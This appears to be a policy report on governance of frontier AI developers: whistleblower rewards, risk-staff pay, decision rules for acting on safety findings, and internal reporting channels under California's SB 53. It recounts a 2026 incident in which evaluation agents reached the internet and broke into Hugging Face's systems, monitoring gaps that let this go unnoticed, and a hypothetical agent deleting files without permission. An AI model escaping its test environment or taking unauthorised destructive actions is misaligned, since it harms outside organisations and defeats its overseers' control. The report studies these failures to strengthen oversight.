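Results also vary a lot over time. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*), but over the full year it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Future awards may shrink because the penalties that fund them are falling. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts monetary relief from SEC enforcement at about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026, a continued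 decline.

Most studies find that rewards lead to more reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a federal law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The researchers found no evidence that the stronger incentive led to more frivolous suits.

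Health care differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) avoided this problem by using court rulings that made suing under the same law more or less attractive. Whistleblowers filed more suits after rulings that favoured them, and the government joined a larger share of those suits, so the quality of the suits does not seem to have fallen.

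In 2014, Britain's financial regulators saw no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Ten years later, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, found that rewards did increase the number, as Whistleblower Network News noted. But in survey experiments for *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel found that a reward sometimes made people less willing to report, particularly if they already felt a moral duty to do so.

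### Rewards for reports about AI

California's SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation. If it paid an SEC-style share of 10% to 30%, the employee in the example would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from a maximum fine, or 14% to 43% of her expected loss. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because the fine must be more than $1 million to qualify for an award. For a 30% award to match her loss, the fines would have to total about $2.3 million, or $4.7 million if she thought the state would win only half the time.

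Awards under securities law can be much larger. Sayidali and colleagues mention an $18 million penalty that the SEC imposed in fiscal 2024 over agreements that silenced whistleblowers. An award on a penalty of that size would be $1.8 million to $5.4 million. AI staff can already claim SEC awards if their employer misled investors about safety, but not for reporting dangers that involve no securities violation.

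The case for dedicated AI rewards rests partly on fairness, since people who protect the public should not end up worse off for it. There is less evidence specific to whistleblowers who report dangers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that financial incentives played a role in 27% of its cases, although rewards were rarely available, and recommends paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of any sanction. However, everyone in the sample spoke up, so the figure does not tell us how many people who stayed silent would have come forward for a reward.

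Opponents of rewards expect false alarms. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and roughly 12,000 of them came from two people. At half an hour each, those 12,000 would take one official more than three years to read. An AI agency with a dozen people able to interpret test logs could not handle that many tips. The SEC can bar people who submit three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. An AI agency would also need a quick way to set aside tips that contain no technical detail.

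Companies also fear that rewards will lead staff to go straight to the government. This matters in AI because a company can withdraw a dangerous model within hours, while an agency may take months to open a case. The SEC's experience is fairly reassuring. In its fiscal 2021 report, the SEC said that more than three-quarters of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. The proportion may be lower among all tipsters, including those who received no award.

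The risk to secrets is harder to dismiss, because an employee hoping for a large award may copy far more than a report needs, and a thief could steal any of those copies. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a clear reporting process can help manage the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of sensitive information. A reward scheme could pay only for confidential reports to a named agency and reduce the award of anyone who took model weights or other material the report did not require. Someone willing to sell secrets could probably get more money from a rival than from a reward scheme.

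A percentage reward requires a fine, and a fine requires a broken rule, so an employee would receive nothing for reporting a danger that is still legal or for giving an early warning that prevented a violation. A public fund that made fixed payments or replaced lost pay and equity would suit these cases better, but officials would then have to judge the seriousness of a danger that never caused harm.

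### Pay that leaves risk staff free to object

A company can reduce what staff lose by objecting without waiting for a new law. The simplest change is to separate risk staff's bonuses from releases, so that an evaluator earns the same whether the model ships on time, late or never. European Union law already requires something similar of banks, which must pay risk and compliance staff for meeting their own function's objectives, independently of the results of the business they check. Tying promotions or a company-wide bonus to launches can undo the benefit. A board can check for this by comparing evaluators' total pay in years with and without a delayed release.

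Deferring pay, another banking rule, suits the executives who approve launches. EU banks must hold back at least 40% of the variable pay of staff whose decisions create significant risk, generally for four or five years, and at least 60% of particularly large amounts. The bank can reduce or reclaim the money if the employee's conduct causes serious losses. An AI executive on such terms would still have money at stake when a model's harms came to light. Deferring an evaluator's pay, though, would increase the amount that an employer could threaten to withhold. A company should defer the pay of the people who approve releases but not that of evaluators, and independent directors should decide on any clawback.

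The equity plan would guarantee access to share sales by letting everyone with vested shares, including former staff, sell the same percentage at the same price. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, by contrast, the employee in the example could have counted on selling only two-thirds of her $3 million in vested shares after a dismissal. A company could also let dismissed staff keep vesting for a year. If her $2 million in unvested shares would vest evenly over two years, the promises would change her expected loss as follows.

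| Company's promise | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | $0.7 million |
| One more year of vesting after dismissal | $0.5 million |
| Guaranteed access to share sales | $0.4 million |
| Both | $0.2 million |

A company will reasonably want an exception for serious misconduct, because it should not have to keep paying someone who stole model weights. But a manager can also allege misconduct to punish a critic. Someone outside the critic's chain of command should decide whether the exception applies, and the critic's shares should keep vesting until then.

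Bonuses for compliance are the riskiest of these measures, and they require a way to assess compliance. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose independent reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework, which could be used for this. They distinguish these from reviews of whether the framework is adequate, so staff could earn a full bonus for following a weak one. They also warn that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, and tying bonuses to the results would give employees another reason to do so.

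American workplace regulators warned in 2012 that prizes for injury-free months could discourage workers from reporting injuries. An AI company that pays a bonus for having no incidents may likewise get fewer reports of incidents. Paying for each defect found would encourage trivial findings. It is safer to reward work that a reviewer can check, such as finishing the planned tests and confirming that fixes work.

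Whatever scheme a company chooses, its board should compare the refresher grants, bonuses and share-sale access of staff who raised concerns with those of colleagues at the same grade. Because only a few people raise concerns each year, one small grant proves little. But if all three people who objected to a launch received less than their peers, the board should ask their managers to explain each decision.

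## Giving risk staff the authority to act on what assessments find

Even if an evaluator's pay is secure, her company may still release a model with the defect she reported. Several other people handle her finding before the release decision, and most of them have a launch date to meet.

### The path of a finding

Suppose a company plans to release an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to organise files on office computers. The impact assessment starts with a scope, which the product manager usually drafts. The manager can narrow the assessment by leaving out a use or a group of people, without having to refuse anything. If the scope covers only "the released product", for example, nobody will assess what the agent might do during the company's own tests. Risk staff need the power to add items to the scope, and anyone who removes an item should sign for the removal and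 give a reason.

Engineering managers have the most control over testing, because they decide which version of the model evaluators get, when they get it and how much computing power they can use. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a file in one task out of 200. Evaluators who run 600 test tasks have only about a 5% chance of missing the fault (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a manager cuts the run to 100 tasks, that chance rises to 61%. Evaluators who miss the fault will write "no deletions observed" in either case, so they should also state how many tasks they ran and how rare a fault they could have missed.

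The company should also consult the staff who will use the agent and the people it could harm, such as customers whose records are in those files. It can describe the planned use without revealing the model if lawyers raise the fair concern that the model is still secret. Under the EU's data protection law, a company assessing high-risk processing must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", but may protect its commercial interests while doing so.

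A product team can easily weaken consultation, since it often chooses whom to ask and summarises the answers. Published guidance offers little help with this. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that many called for a wide range of people to take part. With few exceptions, the toolkits gave no advice on how to involve them or deal with the balance of power inside a company.

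A manager editing a risk assessment can change "severe" to "notable" or move a number to an appendix. Lawyers may want the assessment to go through them so that legal privilege keeps it out of court. Companies are entitled to confidential legal advice, but a privileged memo may never reach the engineers who could fix the fault. If the evaluator's original wording stays attached to the final version, along with the name of everyone who edited it, readers can see where the findings were softened.

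Reviewers can weaken a finding by asking for more evidence until after the launch. They can also miss it if the product team sends them 80 pages the evening before the meeting. After the review, an executive decides whether to fix the fault, delay or restrict the release, or accept the risk. Accepting a risk is often right, because no product is free of defects, but someone has to sign the acceptance and state when it expires.

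Companies accept many findings but don't follow through on them. For example, the product team might promise a fix after launch, but then the engineer responsible changes teams and somebody closes the ticket without a retest. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The 80% includes auditors who were ignored only once, so the share of recommendations that fail may be much lower.

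### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Two interview studies describe how this path worked before frontier developers had written safety frameworks. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked what helps or hinders work on responsible AI inside companies. They held 26 semi-structured interviews with people who did this work, then sorted the practices that came up into common, emerging and hoped-for.

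Companies commonly lacked accountability, made poorly informed trade-offs against performance, had misaligned incentives, and acted only under outside pressure. Some had begun to use organisation-wide frameworks and to look for harms in advance. Interviewees hoped that companies would one day count effects on society among their results. The researchers took early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where one recommendation was to give people at several levels of a company veto power.

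Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. They describe the main problem as "decoupling", meaning that a company's formal policy, its daily practice and the results diverge. Engineers and product managers were usually friendly to the ethics staff. But without support from senior leaders, the ethics staff had no authority or resources and had to rely on persuasion.

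Ethics staff struggled to persuade colleagues when their advice threatened a launch. Companies that rewarded measurable gains gave little credit for avoiding harm, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. Anyone who pressed a point took a personal risk, which Ali and colleagues found was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Both samples are small and non-random. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the staff with the most serious stories may be missing. The interviewees also worked largely on fairness and similar harms, whereas an evaluator who tests for hacking ability today can usually cite a measured result.

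The 2026 evidence comes from individuals and leaked documents rather than interview samples, but it supports the finding about launches. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told NPR the company's culture was "broken". OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

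Individuals may also still be at risk. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers OpenAI's disputed dismissal of the three researchers. Access to leadership does seem to have improved, since risk staff at a frontier developer can often get an answer from a top executive. Their bigger problem is the lack of any rule about what must happen after they have been heard.

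### Why employees stay silent

Everyone in these accounts spoke up, but many employees don't. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light, for example as a troublemaker. Airlines have for decades trained crews to speak up, yet the 1,751 crew members whom Bienefeld and Grote surveyed for *Silence That May Kill* (2012) reported staying silent in about half of the situations that worried them.

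People also overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange asked 149 students to write a statement encouraging others to join a plainly harmful experiment. The students could refuse, or report the experimenter to an ethics committee. About 77% wrote the statement, 14% refused and 9% reported him. Of another 138 students who only had the situation described to them, 65% predicted that they would report him. The students had no career at stake, so the 9% figure may not apply to company staff, but the gap of more than 50 percentage points is a good reason to distrust what staff say in surveys about whether they would raise a safety concern.

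*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies and found that employees' sense of safety was tied more closely to withholding fewer concerns, while their belief that they could have an impact was tied more closely to speaking up. Protecting risk staff from punishment therefore won't be enough to get them to speak up if their findings never change a decision.

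A company can make speaking up an ordinary part of the job by requiring each evaluator to write "release", "do not release" or "cannot tell" before the review meeting and before any executive gives a view. An evaluator with doubts would then have to write something false to hide them, which is harder than staying silent. Anyone afraid to sign their answer can still report concerns anonymously.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

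Some months before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and other organisations, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report based on the emails, adds that the company introduced no extra security protocols, according to the two employees.

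OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes other missed signals. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. On 5 July the security team opened an incident over related activity, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. The team made repairs, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face within a week, and OpenAI did not discover this until 19 and 20 July.

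Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, wrote to OpenAI in September, pointing out that its security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the evaluations continued after both alerts. Sabin (2026) likewise concluded in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

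OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what the models could do. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly training frontier models and using them inside the company, and this monitoring did not cover the evaluations behind the breach. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. In a later replay, the warning came more than 30 hours ahead, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

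Neither OpenAI's account of the incident nor its 31 August reply to Congress mentions the two emails. Constantin reported a letter in which 20 House Democrats complained that the reply omitted the emails. According to a Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for such reports, but recognises that it has to improve faster.

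Judging the executives fairly would require facts that are not public, even though the emails look damning after the breach. Nobody has published the two anonymous employees' full emails, so we don't know how specific they were. We also don't know how many similar warnings had come to nothing. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal concerns about security back to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Executives who have heard warnings for four years without a disaster may start to discount them, which is one reason not to leave the decision to their impression of each email.

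After the breach, OpenAI's main changes included better monitoring, which the two employees had found lacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Adding monitors to one set of tests in the spring would have taken much less computing and time, although the monitors OpenAI had then may have caught less than its current ones.

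OpenAI also changed who can make some decisions. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, staff are expected to pause the activity. The company is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research workloads were still paused in mid-August until they could meet a tougher security standard, so the new rules were delaying research.

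The rule for restarting tests matters as much as the rule for stopping them. The security team intervened on 5 July, but the tests resumed before anyone had connected the incident with the observation from May. Staff might have made the connection if they had been required to search earlier findings before each restart.

### Four decision rules

When risk staff and a product team disagree, a company can treat the risk staff's objection as advice, require a written reply to it, give risk staff a veto, or send the dispute to the board.

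Letting risk staff only advise is the quickest option, and a false alarm does almost no harm because the product team can ignore it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework largely worked this way, with an internal advisory group making recommendations and company leaders deciding. The weakness is that a manager who wants to launch can simply not act on the advice. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives could only advise.

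A manager who has to answer an assessment in writing before the release cannot ignore its findings. The reply takes perhaps a day and creates a record that a later manager or a court can read. Managers under pressure may paste in stock answers, so the reply should state what evidence would change the decision.

A veto gives the strongest protection against a bad launch, but each false alarm holds up the whole launch. The person who holds the veto is blamed for every late product and can seldom prove that using it prevented a disaster. A chief executive who finds the veto inconvenient can also appoint someone who will never use it.

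Escalating a dispute moves it to people who do not have to deliver the product. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA set up a technical authority separate from its programme managers, and its engineers can take a formal dissent up to the head of the agency. Company directors are harder to reach than the head of NASA is for those engineers, and they may know little about AI. Many also own shares, and if only the chief executive briefs them, they will hear just one side.

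An invented example compares the costs of four rules for handling objections from risk staff. The staff object to ten releases and are right about one. Each day of delay costs $1 million, and a full stop lasts ten days. A release waits one day for a written reply or three days for a board decision, and those days count towards the ten if it is stopped. A veto stops all ten releases. Under the other rules, the decision-makers stop 30% of the releases where the objection is mistaken. They stop the dangerous one 30% of the time if the objection is only advice, 50% if they must reply in writing and 80% if the board decides. For the board, the expected cost of delay is (10 × $3m) + (0.8 + 9 × 0.3) × $7m = $54.5m. The other columns add the expected harm, which depends on how much damage the dangerous release would do.

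| Rule | Cost of delay | Total if the damage is $50m | Total if it is $200m | Total if it is $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | $30m | $65m | $170m | $730m |
| Written reply | $39m | $64m | $139m | $539m |
| Board decides | $55m | $65m | $95m | $255m |
| Veto | $100m | $100m | $100m | $100m |

The veto is the most expensive of the four rules for the smallest danger, where the other three cost about the same, and by far the cheapest for the largest danger. A company should therefore reserve vetoes for dangers that could do enormous damage and use written replies for ordinary defects.

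The table also suggests that companies left to themselves may choose weak rules because they don't expect to pay for all the damage. If the damage is $200 million but the company expects to pay only a quarter of it, the $50 million column shows the company's own losses. Its executives could calculate correctly and still see no reason to give risk staff more than an advisory role. But delay also harms people outside the company, such as customers waiting for a security fix, and the calculation should include that harm too. Risk staff might also object less often if each objection cost $10 million, which would reduce false alarms but could again keep them from raising real risks.

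Whichever rule a company picks, it has to cover internal tests as well as releases. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But that power would not have stopped tests of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because it was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee oversaw the review after the breach, according to a company statement in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

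The people with authority to act on risk assessments should not have to weigh safety against their own deadlines. 杨 writes that, according to OpenAI employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, while Sam Altman was not closely involved. A security chief is an obvious choice for such decisions, but a president also has to think about the company's products. When security and product goals conflict, people who weren't involved in the decision may not learn that there was a choice.

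### A rule with deadlines and owners

The company with the file-organising agent could combine these approaches. It would name a person and a deputy for each role below, so that findings are not delayed when someone is on holiday.

| Step | Owner | Deadline | If the owner misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the finding in the evaluator's own words | Evaluator | Same working day | Head of evaluations logs it |
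| Grade it critical, serious or minor | Head of evaluations | 1 working day | It counts as critical |
| Reply in writing: fix it, dispute it or ask to accept the risk | Product lead | 3 working days | The release pauses |
| Rule on the dispute or request | Chief risk officer | 2 working days | The board's risk committee takes over |
| Decide any appeal | Two directors on that committee | 3 working days | The release stays paused |
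| Retest the fix | An evaluator who did not work on it | Before release | The release stays paused |

A finding graded critical pauses the release immediately. A serious one pauses it only if somebody misses a deadline, and a minor one needs a reply but not a ruling. A dispute can last at most nine working days, not counting the time to make a fix. The chief risk officer has a veto over critical findings, and either side can appeal. If the person responsible for any step delays, the release stays on hold or the decision passes to someone else, so nobody can get a product released by failing to respond.

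In a hypothetical case, an evaluator logs on Monday 5 October that an AI agent deleted files without permission in 4 of 600 tasks. On Tuesday the head of evaluations grades the finding critical, which pauses a release planned for Wednesday 14 October. The product lead replies on Friday that the deleted files were temporary copies. On Tuesday 13 October the chief risk officer rules that two of the files were customer records and orders a fix.

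Engineers make the agent ask before it deletes anything. A second evaluator reruns the 600 tasks and sees no wrongful deletions. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. The company releases the agent on 21 October, a week late. If the product lead had been right about the temporary copies, the release could have been on time, and the false alarm would have taken a few hours of staff time.

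Tests already under way need a faster rule, because a model can do damage in less than nine days. Anyone on duty should be able to stop a run without asking permission. Restarting it should require signatures from someone in security and the head of evaluations, after both have searched the log for earlier findings about the same system. OpenAI's 30-minute limit is a sensible default for automated alerts. It will stop some harmless work. If monitors raise 40 alerts a week and staff cannot clear one in ten of them in time, four runs will stop each week. The company should count these stops and improve the monitors rather than lengthen the limit after a busy month.

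Risk staff will sometimes be wrong, and they need to know that an honest mistake will not hurt them. The company can still learn from how often retests confirm their critical findings. If retests confirm only one in 20, the evaluators may need better tests or a clearer definition of "critical". If retests confirm all of them, the evaluators are probably reporting too little.

### How failure shows

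A board can find most failures to act on findings by comparing the log of findings with the release calendar. The easiest to spot are findings that have no owner, or that are assigned to "the safety team" or to someone who has left the company. If 12 of 60 open findings have no current owner, the company has in effect accepted those 12 risks without making a decision about them.

Dates are also hard to disguise. An assessment whose final signature came three days after launch did not influence the launch, however thorough it was. The version number matters as much, because engineers may have changed the model after evaluators tested it. A director can check both for five releases picked at random.

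Companies need exceptions, but a reviewer who approves every request may not be scrutinizing them. If a careful reviewer would refuse one request in five, the chance of 15 approvals in a row would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. Such a run could also mean that staff ask only when they have a strong case, so the board should read a few of the requests before drawing a conclusion. Exceptions that the same manager renews every quarter are a worse sign, because they have in effect replaced the policy.

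Comparing drafts shows where findings were softened. If evaluators graded ten findings critical and the final reports contain only two of them, someone should be able to explain each of the other eight. An empty objection log is also suspicious, because many people keep quiet about things that worry them.

Casar asked OpenAI what level it had assigned the models in the breach under its own safety framework, who had assigned it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. In his September letter, he listed these among the questions the company had not answered. A company that keeps a log of these decisions could answer all of them in an afternoon. A board can ask its own managers the same questions about the next model before testing starts.

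## Building an internal channel for concerns

A log of findings works well for defects that evaluators find in planned tests. It does little to help an engineer outside the risk team who notices that someone has switched off a safeguard, or an evaluator whose complaint is about the person who grades the findings. Both need an internal channel that does not go through their own managers.

### Designing the procedure

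The channel should be open to everyone who works on the company's systems, including contractors, outside evaluators and former staff. It should cover breaches of law, breaches of the company's own safety framework, and dangers that break no rule. Requiring people to name a broken rule on the report form will deter those who have found a danger but no violation. Personal grievances belong with human resources, but the recipient should sort the reports, because an employee whose manager excluded her after she objected to a launch has both a grievance and a safety concern.

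Ganz and Koch want the channel to be independent of executives and the legal team, ideally reporting to the board. Company lawyers can help an investigation because they know what the company must report and to whom. But their duty is to the company, so an employee who tells them about a danger may be helping them prepare a defence against her. A compliance officer who answers to a board committee can take the lawyers' advice without giving them control of the investigation.

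Many companies hire an outside firm to run a website for anonymous reports. The reporter gets a random password and logs in later to read and answer the investigators' questions. This hides her name, but in a small team the report itself may identify her. If it quotes a test result that only five people had seen, and three of them argued for releasing the product, the product lead may suspect the other two. The recipient can reduce this risk by paraphrasing the report before passing it on, and investigators can request records from several projects instead of one. The company should also forbid managers from searching access logs for the author. These steps don't help someone who has already made the same point in a meeting. A dated receipt for her report and a check on her pay and duties over the following year would protect her better.

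Reports about executives need a separate route. The website can have staff name the people a report concerns, then remove those people from the list of recipients before sending anything. A report about the chief executive should go to an independent director who took no part in the disputed decision and can hire outside investigators with a budget the chief executive doesn't control.

Ganz and Koch point to the European Union's deadlines, which require recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. These may suit a report of expenses fraud, but they are far too slow for one about a model under test. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face within a week of the security team's first intervention. Within one working day, the company should therefore acknowledge a safety report and give a technical judgement on whether the danger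 is immediate. It can then send monthly updates and give a final answer within 90 days.

A reporter who disagrees with the answer should be able to appeal to two independent directors, who read her original report as well as the investigator's summary. To keep appeals manageable, the company could limit them to one per report and to claims that the investigator missed evidence, had a conflict of interest or reached an unreasonable conclusion.

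Each case record should include the dates, who handled the case, the check for conflicts of interest, the evidence, the decision and any fix. The reporter's identity, if known, belongs in a separate file that only the person who received the report can open. Keeping the factual record separate from legal advice makes it harder for the company to later withhold the whole history as privileged.

### What SB 53 requires

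The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes part of this compulsory for any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies have the following duties.

1. It must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
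2. The process must be open to a covered employee who believes in good faith that the company has violated the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
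3. Every month, the company must tell the reporter how the investigation stands and what it has done in response.
4. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by one of them, this duty does not apply to that person.
5. It must notify covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice, which new and remote staff must also receive, or in writing each year with an acknowledgement from each of them. This duty applies to smaller frontier developers too.

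The monthly update in effect requires two-way communication, because a company can't update someone it can't reach. The statute leaves much else to the company. It does not define "reasonable", set a deadline for the first reply, require an independent investigator or provide for an appeal. An engineer with no risk duties has no right to use the channel, although California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation. The directors might not hear of a report for three months. If the report accuses the chief executive, the other officers, most of whom work for the chief executive, may still receive it.

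Enforcement is also weak. The law sets no fine for failing to run a channel, though it does fine companies for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own safety frameworks. An employee could sue, and the court could award her legal fees if she won. A company that wanted to show it was serious could write the channel into its safety framework, which would make failing to run it subject to a fine.

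### What companies have published

The fullest comparison of companies' reporting systems is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index scored companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a reporting system, using public documents and their survey answers. By 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI had published a full policy and Anthropic a partial one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none.

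| Company | Public policy | Anonymous reports | Published deadlines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covers breaches of its safety framework | Yes | None | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | None, but Google's code of conduct lists channels | Yes | None | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full | Yes | For misconduct only | 5.4 |
| Meta | None, but its code of conduct summarises one | Planned for AI risks | None | 4.7 |
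| xAI | None | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | None | 1.0 |

The index did not rate Microsoft but named it among the large companies that publish annual statistics on their reporting systems. None of the AI companies in the table does so.

OpenAI's policy, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), treats safety concerns very differently from misconduct. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a law or policy. A safety concern has no deadline and gets no formal investigation. The compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee.

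OpenAI reasons that safety concerns need a lot of context and that people can disagree about them in good faith. Both points are true, but the channel still has a large gap. Two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. If they had used this channel instead, the compliance team could have closed the case after confirming that the executives knew about the problem and had made their decision.

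The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI staff who raise concerns, made 13 recommendations on OpenAI's earlier policy for raising concerns. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new policy meets eight of them at least partly. One improvement was giving the compliance team the central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier channels for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. But AIWI found no appeal route and no commitment to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may do these things without writing them down. OpenAI also goes further than SB 53 requires by opening its anonymous line to all staff.

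Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, while an internal policy covers legal violations and other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Both are executives, and the Future of Life Institute gave the March 2026 version a score of 0 for a separate route to the board. A February revision added a way for people who are unsure to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions.

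Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure that would send every report about AI dangers to its Chief AI Officer. That gets a senior person's attention, but the officer may well be responsible for the decision at issue. xAI's policy was narrower, explicitly covering only violations of law, according to the company's own survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

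### The campaign for publication

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then evidence of how well those policies work. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that this would let staff compare employers and outsiders point out gaps, without companies giving away trade secrets. Publishing results is common elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

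xAI's stated reason for secrecy, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), was that the policy applied only to its employees. This is a weak reason, since job applicants might like to read it too. A company could more reasonably worry that a plaintiff would quote each published promise in court, although the same plaintiff could probably obtain an internal policy during the lawsuit.

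Since the campaign began, Anthropic has published its partial policy and OpenAI has expanded its own. It is hard to say how much credit AIWI deserves, because OpenAI told AIWI that its revision was already under way, and SB 53 was about to take effect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also encourages such changes. Its signatories commit to inform workers of their whistleblower protection policy every year, according to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*.

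### Do staff know and trust their channels?

AIWI, a whistleblower support group, interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier developers, and reports that a large share did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. In a separate anonymous survey, one person found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure, and another expected that someone who reported a concern would face subtle consequences rather than be fired. AIWI gives no sample size, response rate or breakdown by company for the interviews or the survey, and people who talk to such a group are probably more worried than their colleagues. The answers are evidence that some staff distrust their reporting channels, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

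A company could use an anonymous survey to check inexpensively whether staff feel safe raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute suggests, as good practice, that at least 70% of staff should agree in such a survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen employees agreed, the true figure for a large company would probably lie between 61% and 79%. The survey should also ask factual questions, such as where to send a report about the chief executive, because people can feel confident about a channel they couldn't find. An outside firm should collect the answers and withhold results for very small teams, where one unhappy reply would be easy to trace.

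### Evidence that channels work

More than three-quarters of the insiders who received SEC awards had first reported internally, which is good evidence that staff use internal channels. These cases are of little use for judging whether the channels work, because each one ended with a government penalty, and a concern that a company resolved promptly would seldom lead to an SEC award.

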